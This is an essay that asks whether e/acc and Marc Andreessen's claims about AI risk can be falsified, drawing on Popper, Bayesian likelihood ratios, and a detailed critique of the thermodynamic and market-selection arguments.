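# Can any evidence count against accelerationist views of AI risk?

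## What do accelerationists claim about AI risk, and what would count against a claim?

AI accelerationists hold that AI development should go as fast as possible and that the risks of AI give no good reason to slow it. The dispute is mainly about the risk of catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably irreversible loss caused by AI. Many AI researchers and some heads of AI companies take that possibility seriously. Accelerationists reply that the fear is mistaken, that the benefits of speed outweigh the danger, or, quite often, both. Whether any evidence could count against them depends on exactly what they assert, which takes some work to establish because the view has more than one source and these don't share all their premises.

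### The movement and its texts

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), began on Twitter. In *Tech Strikes Back*, published in The New Atlantis, Nadia Asparouhova, a writer who follows technology subcultures, traces it to late-night voice chats during the Covid pandemic among engineers disappointed by large technology companies. One of them, posting as Beff Jezos, announced the movement in May 2022. In December 2023, Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a theoretical physicist by training who had left a machine-learning job to start a company. The movement's name is a jab at effective altruism, which tries to calculate how to do the most good and had come to treat AI as a major danger.

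The reasoning from physics is in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of short points that Verdon and a second pseudonymous founder, bayeslord, posted in July 2022. They start from dissipative adaptation, a hypothesis about how matter organises itself when energy flows through it, and extend it to life, intelligence, companies and finally capitalism, which they regard as a form of intelligence in its own right. They use this account to answer people worried about AI. They argue that regulators cannot steer a chaotic society, because any model simple enough for humans to understand is too crude for the job, and that heavy regulation suppresses the variety that adaptation needs. They also argue that nobody need fear a mindless "zombie" superintelligence, since conscious kinds of intelligence would outcompete it. Verdon and bayeslord profess no particular loyalty to biology, so they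 do not regard a future of machine minds as a loss in itself.

The other main source is Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the browser company Netscape and of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which published his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023. Andreessen discusses five fears about AI and rejects four: that it will kill everyone, ruin society, destroy jobs or produce crippling inequality. He calls the first a category error, arguing that AI is code that people own and control, and that it has no goals of its own because it is not alive. He accepts the fifth fear, that AI will help bad people do bad things, but thinks existing criminal law and AI-powered defences can deal with it. He ranks China winning the AI race as the greatest risk.

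*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published four months later, is longer and reads more like a creed. Andreessen claims that technology and free markets solve material problems and that any slowing of AI will cost lives. He lists "existential risk" as one of the names for what he calls a sixty-year campaign of demoralisation. He also says that techno-optimism is a material philosophy, not a political one. Meyer (2023) rejected that denial within a day, in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. The manifesto closes with a list of "patron saints", headed by the Twitter accounts of Beff Jezos and bayeslord.

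The two strands are allied, but their doctrines differ in a way that affects how they can be tested. Andreessen insists that machines work for people and always will. Verdon expects intelligence to move off its biological base and wants to speed up that move. Signs that AI systems were displacing humans from control would be awkward for Andreessen's view, but Verdon might see them as progress.

Accounts also differ somewhat on how reckless the movement is. Roose, in *The Automation Race*, described it in 2023 as wanting no guardrails or gatekeepers at all, whereas Asparouhova reports that both founders have repeatedly supported work on aligning AI with human welfare and object only to being guided by fear. In an interview after the 2024 election, Marketplace's *Trump's election syncs up with tech backlash against gloom and guilt*, she said that e/acc was not really a coherent ideology but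 more an umbrella for several subcultures. If she is right, it is not useful to ask whether "accelerationism" as a whole is falsifiable, and each claim has to be assessed separately.

Accelerationist politics now extends beyond the people who use the label. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) describes an accelerationist doctrine in the White House, with Andreessen on the president's science council and Donald Trump telling a friendly summit audience in September that fears of AI catastrophe were a "hoax". One observation had briefly unsettled the doctrine in May, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials enough that they considered reviewing the most advanced models before release. Trump weakened the planned 90-day review after industry leaders warned that it would slow American labs. In late September he presided over the signing of a 308-word voluntary safety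 pact. Under the pact, labs set up internal teams to monitor their own progress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026).

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) found that pro-acceleration groups struggled to turn their money into victories in November, when Democrats took Congress. Leading the Future, a campaign network that Andreessen backs, did see 41 of its 48 congressional candidates elected, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, though many of them were running in safe seats. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) summarizes the network's beliefs: AI will bring abundance, regulation entrenches incumbents and helps China, and one federal law should override state laws. Most of these are factual claims about what AI and regulation do, which an election cannot settle.

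### What a claim forbids

It is fair to expect testable claims from Andreessen, at least, because he accepts that standard. In his manifesto he says he believes in the scientific method and in testing ideas empirically, and in the a16z essay he faults the people who fear AI for offering no testable hypothesis.

The standard used here comes from Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher of science, who set it out in *Logik der Forschung* (1934), published in English as *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. To distinguish empirical science from everything else, he proposed that a scientific theory must rule something out. A theory compatible with every possible course of events doesn't help anyone predict what will happen. We can therefore judge how informative a claim is about the world by asking which observations it rules out. Each of these is a falsifier, meaning an observation that would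 count against the claim if somebody made it.

Popper liked to illustrate this with two theories he had met in Vienna as a young man. Einstein's general relativity implied that starlight grazing the sun would bend by about 1.75 seconds of arc, twice what a Newtonian calculation gave, and astronomers could check this during the 1919 eclipse. If they had found no bending, that would have been strong evidence against the theory. Alfred Adler's psychology, which explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority, faced no such test. Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save the child. Adler could say that the first man needed to prove he dared to commit a crime, and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. The theory could explain both men's behaviour, and could have explained a man who did nothing as well.

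In Popper's account, Marxism failed differently. It began with testable predictions about revolution, and when those turned out wrong, its followers reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. This is probably the more useful warning for a political movement, because a doctrine can stop being testable through the way its followers defend it, even if its wording stays the same.

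Part of the question is pure logic, and one can settle it before any evidence comes in. Take "every number 12 bus stops at the hospital". One ride on a number 12 that sails past the hospital refutes it, and no number of rides that do stop there will prove it, because the next bus may behave differently. "There is a spare key somewhere" works the other way round. Finding the key proves it, but no search refutes it, since the key may be wherever nobody has looked yet. (Naming a place changes this. Anyone can refute "there is a spare key in this drawer" in ten seconds.)

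"Every illness has a cure" combines the two forms, since it means that for every illness there is some treatment that cures it. J. W. N. Watkins, a colleague of Popper's at the London School of Economics, called such sentences "all-and-some" statements in the late 1950s. Nobody can prove this one, because there may always be another illness. Refuting it is also impossible, because that would require showing that some illness has no cure, which is a claim about every possible treatment, including those nobody has invented.

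| Form | Everyday example | Can observation prove it? | Can observation refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | Every number 12 bus stops at the hospital | No | Yes, with one bus |
| Bare existence | There is a spare key somewhere | Yes, with one key | No |
| All-and-some | Every illness has a cure | No | No |
| All-and-some with limits | Each of these ten illnesses will have a licensed cure by 2035 | Yes | Yes |

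Andreessen's claim that there is no material problem "that cannot be solved with more technology" is a clear example of the third form. It means that for every material problem, there is some technology that solves it. He supports the claim by pairing problems with inventions: starvation with the Green Revolution, darkness with electric light, and pandemics with vaccines. Each pair is evidence for the claim, but a problem that technology has failed to solve doesn't refute it, because technology could still solve that problem later.

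Andreessen explicitly includes problems created by technology as well as by nature, so his claim covers any damage AI might do. No amount of damage would refute it, because it sets no deadline for the solution. A testable version could be that for each type of cyberattack AI makes easier, defenders will have a working countermeasure within a year. Because that prediction could turn out false, it would be worth knowing if it were true.

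### Why one failed prediction rarely settles the matter

A single failed prediction seldom refutes a claim, even one with the right logical form. The French physicist Pierre Duhem explained why in 1906. A theory almost never implies anything about what an observer will see unless it is combined with auxiliary assumptions about the instruments, the starting conditions and the absence of interference. When the prediction fails, we can infer that the theory or at least one of these assumptions is false, but not which. The American philosopher W. V. Quine went much further in 1951, arguing that our beliefs about the world are tested against experience together, and that we can keep any of them by adjusting enough of the others.

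By the 1840s, Uranus was visibly off the path that Newton's law of gravitation predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the law and gave up the assumption that astronomers already knew all the planets. He calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and in 1846 Johann Galle, observing from Berlin, found Neptune within a degree of that position. Mercury was also off its predicted path, and in 1859 Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, inside Mercury's orbit. Nobody ever confirmed a sighting, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's motion with a theory that replaced Newton's.

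The two repairs looked equally reasonable in advance. Both were respectable because astronomers could check the new assumption separately, by looking for the planet. Popper based a rule on cases like these. A theory's defenders may change an auxiliary assumption if the change makes the theory rule out more possible observations, but they are making excuses if it only protects the theory from counterevidence.

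Accelerationist arguments also rely on auxiliary assumptions, some of them explicit. In the a16z essay, Andreessen says that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will", a bold claim that evidence could refute. But his argument for it assumes that the market is allowed to function normally and that technology can enter it freely. If AI did bring mass unemployment, a defender could give up the claim or say that the market had never been free enough to test it. Since every real economy has some regulation, the second answer would always be available. It would be fair if the defender had said beforehand how much regulation was too much, and could point to less regulated places where employment had held up. Otherwise, it is hard to distinguish from the way Popper said Marxists rescued their theory from failed predictions.

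People who predict catastrophe can dismiss counterevidence in the same way. They can explain each year without a catastrophe by saying that AI systems are not capable enough yet, so they also face the question of how capable is capable enough.

### Claims about probability

Much of the argument about AI risk concerns probabilities, which evidence can rarely refute outright. A forecaster who gave rain a 10% chance is not proved wrong if it rains. Popper proposed that scientists adopt a convention of treating sufficiently improbable outcomes as if the theory forbade them. This works for a long run of coin tosses, but it works badly for rare or one-off events because there are too few cases to test the probability.

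A better tool for such cases is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Imagine an optimist who puts the chance of a serious AI-caused incident in the coming year at 10%, and a pessimist who puts it at 60%, after both have agreed what counts as serious. If an incident happens, the ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.1, or 6, in the pessimist's favour. If the year passes quietly, it is 0.9 ÷ 0.4, or 2.25, in the optimist's favour. Bayes's theorem then gives the rule for changing one's mind:

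odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

An onlooker who starts out 80% confident in the optimist (odds of 4 to 1) would drop to 40% (2 to 3) after an incident, or rise to 90% (9 to 1) after a year without one. Both outcomes are evidence, though neither refutes either side.

The optimist and the pessimist each assign probabilities to "incident" and "no incident" that add up to 1, so if one outcome favours the pessimist, the other must favour the optimist, at least a little. An accelerationist who treats uneventful years as support therefore concedes that some events would count against accelerationism, even without saying which. When both sides consider an observation equally likely, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the observation favours neither side, however impressive it is. Rapid AI progress in medicine or mathematics is probably an example. Most people who fear catastrophe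 also expect AI to be extremely useful until it becomes dangerous, so its usefulness so far does little to support Andreessen's view over theirs.

### Four kinds of sentence

Evidence can count against a sentence only if the sentence makes a claim about the world. Accelerationist texts mix such claims with other kinds of sentences, often within a paragraph.

Some accelerationist claims are law-like, describing what happens whenever certain conditions hold. For example, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* asserts that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. Other claims are forecasts. In the a16z essay, Andreessen says there is "no question" that a world full of AI will be much safer than today's if people put the effort they now spend on restricting AI into using it for defence. The Andreessen manifesto expresses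 a value when it professes belief "in risk, in leaps into the unknown". Andreessen's June essay proposes a policy, which Fortune (2023) paraphrased as letting companies build AI as fast and aggressively as they want.

Evidence can falsify only law-like claims and forecasts. Values and policies are not true or false, though evidence may well change a person's values. People seldom adopt a policy on values alone, however. The usual case for building AI quickly is that delay will lead to deaths, that lives matter, and that haste will not cause more deaths than it prevents. The first and third premises are forecasts. If evidence refuted the third, anyone who wanted speed in order to save lives would lose their reason for it. Only someone with an unusual tolerance for risk, or with other aims, could still favor speed.

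It can be hard to separate accelerationists' forecasts from their moral judgements. Andreessen writes that any slowdown of AI will lead to deaths, and then that such deaths are a form of murder. The first claim is a forecast about every possible slowdown. A slowdown that led to no deaths would contradict it, although it would be hard to show that nobody had died for lack of a delayed invention. The second claim is a moral judgement, which even excellent evidence against the forecast would not refute. Readers moved by the moral judgement might not notice that the forecast needs evidence.

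A claim that nothing could refute can still be true or useful. "Every illness has a cure" may be true, and it has motivated a lot of useful laboratory research. Watkins made this point about the doctrine that every event has a cause, which no experiment can refute but which has led scientists to look for causes. Nobody could test ancient atomism for some two thousand years, yet it was on the right track. If an accelerationist claim turns out to be compatible with every possible outcome, its defenders cannot present its record so far as a test it might have failed, but it does not follow that AI is dangerous.

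People can also easily mistake a claim whose falsifier nobody has stated for a claim that has none. Popper made this mistake about Darwin's theory of natural selection. In his autobiography of the 1970s he wrote that it was not a testable theory but a "metaphysical research programme", and in 1978 he publicly took that back. The theory had not changed, but he had come to see that it ruled things out. Verdon and bayeslord don't state what would falsify their physics either, but they do name results they rely on, including the Jarzynski and Crooks relations in thermodynamics and Fisher's theorem in population genetics. Those results hold only under definite conditions, and from these one can try to work out what the argument rules out.

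## Does the thermodynamic argument rule anything out?

Verdon and bayeslord offer physics as the reason to expect growth. If the laws of heat and energy make larger and cleverer civilisations more likely, then people who want to slow AI are resisting something close to a law of nature. The reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* has roughly six steps:

1. A theorem in statistical physics links the heat that a process gives off to how unlikely the process is to run backwards.
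2. Because of this, matter with a supply of energy tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy (roughly, disorder). This is dissipative adaptation, and it means that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has adapted in this way.
3. Things that copy themselves are good at using up free energy, so evolution is a special case of the same principle.
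4. Intelligence is a faster form of adaptation, since an organism that notices patterns can find resources sooner.
5. Companies and states are larger organisms made of people, and capitalism adapts by moving resources to the useful ones.
6. There is therefore a thermodynamic bias towards greater and smarter civilisations, a "will of the universe" that e/acc aims to follow.

Physicists have equations for the first step, and some for the second and third. Verdon and bayeslord argue for the later steps by analogy and don't derive anything about companies from the behaviour of particles. They describe the notes as quickly put together, so demanding a proof would be unfair. But most of the argument's authority comes from the word "exponentially" in the second step, and readers can check the source of that word.

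### Crooks's relation

Gavin Crooks published the theorem behind the first step in 1999. It applies to a system that exchanges heat with surroundings at a constant temperature while some outside force pushes on it. Take any path the system might follow, and then the same path in reverse, like a film running backwards, with the outside force reversed as well. Crooks showed that

probability of the reversed path ÷ probability of the path = e^(−Q/kT)

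where Q is the heat that the forward path gives to the surroundings, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. The quantity kT is about the energy of one random molecular kick. A molecular rearrangement that gives off 5 kT of heat is therefore e^5, or about 150, times likelier than the same rearrangement in reverse. The relation is exact, and it holds however hard the outside force pushes.

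*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an analysis on the discussion site LessWrong, illustrates this with billiards. On a table without friction, a shot could run backwards as easily as forwards. On a real table, friction slows the balls and warms the cloth, so the shot could reverse only if the cloth's molecules returned that energy in a coordinated push. A ball struck at walking pace carries about a third of a joule, which is nearly 10^20 times kT at room temperature, so the odds against the shot reversing are something like e^(10^20) to 1.

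The word "exponentially" comes from Crooks's relation, which compares the probability of a path only with that of its own reversal. Showing that the universe favours some futures over others would require a formula that compares different futures. For example, a billiard ball warms the cloth whether it rolls to the left cushion or the right, and in neither case will it spontaneously roll back, but this doesn't help anyone guess which way the player will aim.

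### Why one outcome is likelier than another

Perunov, Marsland and England (2016), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, derived such a formula. Jeremy England, then a physicist at MIT, is the originator of dissipative adaptation, and this is the work on which the LessWrong analysis concentrates. The three physicists considered a large collection of particles that starts in some condition A and could end up in either of two others, B or C, while an outside force drives it. They wrote down a version of Crooks's relation for each outcome and divided one by the other. After some simplifying assumptions, mainly that the driving lasts long enough for the system to forget its exact starting point, they obtained a sum of four terms:

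ln [P(A→B) ÷ P(A→C)] = E + R + D − F

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and each letter stands for B's value minus C's. If the total is positive, B is more likely than C.

- E is closeness to thermal equilibrium. A cup of coffee cools to the temperature of the room, and matter under an outside force keeps some of the same tendency. The outcome nearer to equilibrium gains.
- R is ease of reversal. The outcome from which the system could more easily go back to A gains. This sounds the wrong way round, but a low barrier between two states makes travel easier in both directions, while a state that lies many difficult steps away is hard to reach in the time available and also hard to leave by the same route.
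- D is mean dissipation, the average amount of work that the system absorbs from the outside force and loses as heat on the way to the outcome, measured in units of kT. The outcome with more of it gains.
- F is the spread of that dissipation across the different routes to the outcome. It counts against an outcome, so if two outcomes have the same average, the one with the more consistent dissipation is likelier.

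The third term is the basis of the e/acc claim, and Perunov and colleagues give an example in which it alone makes one outcome more likely than another. A particle sits in the middle of three wells, with equal barriers on either side, so it is equally likely to hop left or right. An outside force then rapidly raises and lowers the left-hand well, together with the barrier in front of it. Most hops to the left happen when that barrier is low. The left-hand well is low then too, so the particle gives off heat as it lands, and a hop to the left dissipates more than a hop to the right. If the undisturbed barrier is 10 kT high, a hop to the left is about 150 times as likely as a hop to the right at the best moment of the cycle, and about 27 times as likely on average.

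The more dissipative outcome is more likely there because the physicists arranged the wells so that the particle could return from either side with equal ease, which removes R from the sum. Suppose B has the same 5-unit advantage in dissipation but lies at the end of a more complicated route, so that its odds of reversal are e^8 (about 3,000) times smaller. If the other two terms are equal, the total is 5 − 8 = −3, which makes B e^3, or about 20, times *less* likely than C, even though it dissipates more. Verdon and bayeslord are right that dissipation has an exponential effect, but the other terms in the formula have one too.

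We usually can't tell how large R is. Perunov and colleagues point out that calculating it requires complete knowledge of every transition the system could make, at which point "we may as well run a fully detailed microscopic simulation". They partly avoid the problem by considering only typical paths, but they still need to compare outcomes that are equally hard to reverse. Calculating R would be extremely difficult for a colony of bacteria, and it isn't clear what the calculation would involve for a choice between two futures of human civilisation.

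The fourth term also creates a problem for e/acc. In a steady state, D and F cancel, however fast the system uses energy. Dissipation makes an outcome more likely only when it accompanies an irreversible change, not when the system repeats the same cycle. So even if we could apply the formula to civilisations, a civilisation would not gain its advantage by running at high power year after year.

### Tests of the physics

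Experiments are unlikely to refute the formula. It follows from the reversibility of mechanics, the conservation of energy and probability, and the stated assumptions, so a system that satisfied the assumptions but violated the formula would be a major discovery. Marsland and England (2017), in *Limits of predictions in thermodynamic systems*, describe theorems of this family as constraints on how systems behave. A constraint rules out some behaviors but may still allow many others.

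Dissipative adaptation is a further, riskier hypothesis. It holds that a large, complicated system has a vast number of possible outcomes that are about equal on E and R, so the last two terms decide between them. The arrangements we see should then have unusual histories of absorbing and shedding energy, and should look as if they had been tuned to whatever was driving them. England has called the existence of so many equally accessible outcomes a speculative hypothesis that needs testing in particular systems. Physicists have since done some of that testing.

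In *Self-Organized Resonance during Search of a Diverse Chemical Space*, Kachman, Owen and England (2017) simulated jiggling particles that react with one another while a rhythmic force pushes on them. The particles formed structures that resonated at the force's frequency, and the extra energy these structures absorbed was key to their stability. A lack of such resonance would have counted against the hypothesis, at least for systems like this one. Perunov and colleagues also mention an experiment in which tiny silver rods, assembling under laser light, came to resonate at the light's frequency.

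A later experiment supports a somewhat different rule, that a driven system spends more time in arrangements where the drive produces less disorderly motion. For *Low rattling* (2021), Chvykov, Berrueta and colleagues, including England, built small robots, each made of three hinged links. A single robot can't travel, because its arms don't touch the table, but several robots inside a ring push one another about. When three robots flapped their arms in a fixed pattern, the group spent more than 99% of its time in only 0.1% of its possible arrangements, performing what the researchers call dances. The researchers could predict which arrangements would dominate from a quantity called rattling, which measures how disorderly the group's motion is in response to the drive.

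Two patterns of arm movement produced largely different sets of dances in the robots. Chvykov and colleagues predicted that if they switched between the patterns at random, only arrangements with low rattling under both would survive. The prediction could easily have failed, but the robots did settle into those arrangements. The result doesn't refute dissipative adaptation, since a system may burn plenty of energy on its way to a calm arrangement. But the robots ended up where the outside force disturbed them least, which bears little resemblance to the e/acc version, in which matter adapts to capture more and more energy.

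England's group never claimed that dissipation must keep rising, and England himself has warned against assuming it. Perunov and colleagues give the example of a wine glass that shatters when a singer holds the right note. The glass absorbs a lot of energy because it resonates, then breaks into pieces that hardly resonate. The final state results from high dissipation, but the pieces absorb energy less well than the glass did. Verdon and bayeslord need dissipation to increase, at least usually, because their claim is about the future, whereas dissipative adaptation is mainly about how a system reached its current state.

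They also say that having more entities which turn free energy into entropy faster is thermodynamically "more optimal". If this means that living things work better the more they dissipate, it is false as a general rule. *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate* (Baiesi and Maes, 2017) gives counterexamples from three models of biological processes. One was kinesin, a protein that carries cargo inside cells and is fuelled by a molecule called ATP. With values fitted to laboratory measurements, raising the ATP concentration from 1 to 10 millimolar always increased dissipation, but the motor's efficiency peaked at about 3.5 millimolar. The second, a chemical oscillator of the kind used to model body clocks, kept time most regularly at an intermediate rate of dissipation. In the third, a model of how cells adjust to a constant stimulus, accuracy had no consistent relation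 to dissipation.

These are models, and Baiesi and Maes had to decide separately for each one what counted as working well. Still, one counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim. They explain, consistent with the four-term formula, that what a system does depends partly on how easily it can move between states in either direction, which dissipation doesn't measure. In their example of a walker driven through obstacles, dissipation rises towards a maximum as the driving force grows, while the walker's progress falls towards zero.

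### Trees, planets and black holes

So the physics rules some things out, and physicists have looked for them. The e/acc version has to extend the physics from particles in a laboratory to planets and civilisations, and *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* mostly examines that step. It accepts the derivation as correct but assesses whether the derivation can predict anything about life that we wouldn't otherwise know.

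The thermodynamic argument begins with four conditions. A system must have internal parts that can move, large-scale properties that an observer can measure, surroundings that exchange heat with it at some temperature, and an outside source that does work on it. A dish of bacteria qualifies if somebody keeps it warm and shakes it regularly. So does the Earth, which receives sunlight and radiates heat into space.

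If a tree and its soil were enclosed by an invisible wall that let through only radiation, the leaves would catch sunlight, store some of its energy as sugar and later burn the sugar, and nearly all the energy would eventually leave as heat. If the tree were dead and rotted, the sunlight would warm the bare soil, and its energy would still leave as heat. The living tree therefore dissipates little or no more energy on average than the dead one, which is closer to equilibrium. Since the tree cannot spread beyond the wall, it will eventually die, and the energy flows give no reason to expect otherwise.

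Two readers objected to this example in the discussion below the analysis. One said that a tree may well dissipate more than bare ground, and the author granted that this depends on details such as the colour of the soil. The other pointed out that if the box is drawn in mid-air, a hundred metres up, sunlight passes straight through it. Any structure in the box that caught the light would then raise dissipation a great deal, even though the ground below would have absorbed the same light a moment later. Whether life gains from the third term therefore depends on where one draws the boundary, which the theory doesn't specify. Anyone who wants a prediction has to choose the box first and then keep to it.

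The comparison between planets avoids some of this trouble. Each square metre of Mercury receives between 4.6 and 10.6 times as much sunlight as a square metre of the Earth, depending on Mercury's position in its orbit. Mercury's radius is only 0.38 of the Earth's, so in total it receives between about two thirds and one and a half times as much. The two planets turn roughly the same amount of sunlight into heat, even though only the Earth has life and an economy.

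Mercury doesn't refute the formula of Perunov and colleagues. A physicist would say that Mercury's heat and lack of air and water block the chemical routes to life, so the formula's other terms outweigh dissipation. That is surely right, but we know it from chemistry and astronomy. To put numbers into the formula for an unfamiliar planet, we would first have to work out which chemical reactions could happen there, and that would mostly tell us whether life could arise. The total flow of energy, which e/acc emphasises, doesn't distinguish Earth, the only planet known to have life, from lifeless Mercury.

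A more basic problem is that the universe as a whole doesn't meet the fourth condition, because so far as anyone knows, nothing outside it does work on it. Ordinary thermodynamics still applies, and implies that the universe will use up its free energy and drift towards a cold equilibrium. Parts of the universe can meet all four conditions for a long time, but the claim that "the universe" favours certain futures applies the theory to the whole, where its main assumption fails.

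Even if we overlook that, black holes produce far more entropy than anything else. In units of Boltzmann's constant, the sun has an entropy of about 10^58, and a black hole of the same mass would have about 10^77. According to the 2010 inventory by the astronomers Chas Egan and Charles Lineweaver, which the LessWrong analysis reproduces, the giant black holes at the centres of galaxies hold over 10^23 times as much entropy as all the stars in the observable universe. The analysis also shows that throwing nutrients into a black hole left by a dead star would always produce more entropy than letting bacteria grow on them.

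The paper's discussion also includes the hypothetical case of a civilisation that uses the galaxy's whole energy output and learns that two small black holes will merge near an inhabited system. By nudging one of them aside, it prevents more entropy than it could produce in billions of years of consuming as much as possible. If we could judge which futures were likely by how much entropy they produce, intelligent life would barely affect the forecast, and would sometimes hinder entropy production.

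### Would stagnation, collapse or a silent galaxy count against it?

Verdon and bayeslord therefore need the weaker claim that civilisations in suitable regions tend, over suitable periods, to capture more free energy and become more intelligent. Several observations look as if they might count against this.

Stagnant energy use might count against the thermodynamic argument. Britain uses less energy today than it did in 1970, although its economy has more than doubled in size, partly because it imports goods whose manufacture uses energy elsewhere and partly because efficient machines need less. Britain still became richer and arguably cleverer without capturing more free energy at home. An accelerationist could reply that one country is too small a system to test the claim, or that regulators held British energy back. They could give the second reply wherever growth slows down, much as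 a defender of Andreessen's claim about jobs can always say that the market was not free enough.

A society's collapse is no better a test. The notes describe trying to hold civilisation in a static equilibrium as a recipe for catastrophic failure, so the collapse of a cautious society would support them. The collapse of a reckless one would be harder to reconcile with them. But they claim only that adaptive systems outperform static ones on "sufficiently long timescales", and they don't say how long is sufficient. Without a stated period, any collapse can be dismissed as a temporary setback, however early it comes and however long recovery takes. Andreessen's claim that every problem will be solved by some technology has the same fault.

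The claim also leaves unclear how strongly thermodynamics favours growth. The LessWrong analysis remarks that somebody thrown out of an aeroplane doesn't get to choose whether to obey gravity. Likewise, if nothing could stop growth, a movement to speed it up would have little to do, and campaigners for a pause would be harmless. If a few laws could stop it, the bias towards growth must be weak compared with human decisions, and we can predict little from it. Verdon and bayeslord could coherently argue that the bias is real but slow and that people can help or hinder it, but they would need to estimate its size, and they give no estimate.

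A silent galaxy is the most promising falsifier of the three. If physics strongly favoured ever larger civilisations, some of the many older planets should have produced one by now, and it should be visible. A civilisation that captured most of a galaxy's starlight would have to release the energy as infrared heat. In 2015, Roger Griffith and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University reported a search for this heat in about 100,000 galaxies. They found none that gave off more than 85% of its starlight as waste heat.

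The lack of any detected life beyond Earth is some evidence against a strong thermodynamic bias towards growth, because it is less probable if the bias is strong than if it is weak. The strength of this evidence depends on how rarely life begins. If the first cell is an extremely unlikely accident, we would expect to detect no life elsewhere, however much thermodynamics helped later on. An accelerationist can reasonably argue this, but must then accept that the unfavourable terms in the formula have held back life almost everywhere for billions of years.

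Verdon and bayeslord don't mention any of these observations as a possible problem, and they name no others in the notes. Yet they have a better defence than most of their critics allow. They claim only that growth is likelier, not that it is certain, and a bias can be real even if many cases go against it. They can drop the careless phrase about the universe and speak of open systems such as planets and solar systems, to which the theory might apply. They can also use the example of the Earth to support their case. Life makes little difference to how much sunlight the Earth turns into heat, but the Earth catches only about one part in two billion of what the sun gives off, and nearly all the rest escapes into space. A civilisation that built collectors around the sun would dissipate vastly more than a lifeless solar system, and Verdon and bayeslord do write in the notes that most free energy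 lies beyond our planet.

This reply answers the objection about the third term, because more intelligence could mean much more dissipation for a civilisation that has left its planet. It doesn't help with the second term. A ring of solar collectors must be among the most complicated objects anyone has proposed making from a cloud of gas and dust, so its odds of reversal are tiny. As in the toy case, the question is whether the gain outweighs the penalty, and neither number is known. The reply does at least make the claim testable, because it implies that astronomers should find such structures wherever civilisations have had enough time to build them.

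### Growth without humans

Even if Verdon is right that physics makes larger and smarter civilisations much more likely, people who worry about AI would still want to know whether those civilisations will include humans. The formula has terms for energy, temperature and the probabilities of moving between states, but none for who or what dissipates the energy. Machines that captured more sunlight than humans do would fit the prediction equally well whether they had worked with their makers, outlived them or killed them. According to the LessWrong analysis, nothing guarantees that the best possible replicator is us and not a "mindless paperclipper", a hypothetical AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips.

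The thermodynamic argument is also consistent with a civilisation that burns its fuel in a few centuries and then destroys itself. Such a civilisation would have dissipated an exceptional amount of energy, even though what remained could dissipate little more.

The likelihood ratio for the risk of catastrophe is therefore close to 1. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone and someone who thinks the idea is absurd can both accept every equation in Perunov and colleagues, and even that intelligence will grow across the galaxy, without changing their estimates. We also can't determine from any result in thermodynamics whether a future without humans would be good.

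Verdon and bayeslord dismiss "zombie" superintelligence because they think it would have a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage". This is at least a prediction about which minds will survive. The thermodynamic part is unsupported, because none of the four terms depends on whether a system is conscious. The evolutionary part is a claim about competition, and it would need evidence about which kinds of AI win when they compete, and why.

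## Does the market-selection argument rule anything out?

Verdon argues that commercial competition will favor reliable AI systems. In a 2023 interview, available as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he said that whoever deploys an AI system "is liable for or should be liable for what ...". On his account, businesses that may have to pay for an AI's mistakes won't want unreliable systems, so the makers of reliable ones will gain customers. He also expects auditing firms to appear without any law requiring them, because buyers will want proof. When Fridman asked whether there was any argument for caution, Verdon replied that "the market will exhibit caution", since companies and consumers don't put money into things that harm them.

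Verdon compared market selection of AI models with the domestication of wolves. People bred the animals that suited them and eventually had dogs. Today people run the models they find useful and drop the others, so he thinks they have a good chance of ending up with models that do what they want.

He made a much broader claim in the same interview, that the world will converge on "whatever configuration of matter or information leads to maximal growth". The claim about liable sellers could easily be false, because it specifies conditions under which safe products should win. It is less clear that the claim about growth could be false.

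### Survival of whatever survives

Suppose that in 2200 the largest civilisation is a cautious one that licenses every AI model. Verdon could say that it had outgrown its rivals and was therefore the configuration that leads to maximal growth. He could say the same if the largest civilisation were reckless or consisted entirely of machines. He does propose a usable measure of growth, energy use. But the civilisation whose energy use grows most will necessarily end up using the most. To predict anything, he would have to say beforehand which features make a civilisation grow.

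Darwin's critics made the same complaint about natural selection. If "the fittest" means "those that survive", then "the fittest survive" is true by definition and explains nothing. The usual answer is to measure fitness independently of survival, and the philosophers Susan Mills and John Beatty gave a well-known version of it in 1979. They considered identical twins, one of whom is killed by lightning while the other lives and has children. If fitness were the number of offspring an organism actually leaves, the survivor would be much fitter than its exact copy, which is absurd. Mills and Beatty therefore defined fitness as a propensity, like the fragility of a glass that is never dropped. An organism's fitness is roughly the number of offspring it can be expected to leave, given its physical make-up and its surroundings.

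Biologists can often estimate this propensity before they know which organisms survive. Between 2001 and 2007, Michael Majerus, a Cambridge geneticist, released nearly 5,000 peppered moths. Soot had once blackened English trees and hidden dark moths, but the bark was now clean, so birds should have found them more easily. The birds did eat a larger share of the dark moths than of the pale ones. The opposite result would have been evidence against the camouflage explanation.

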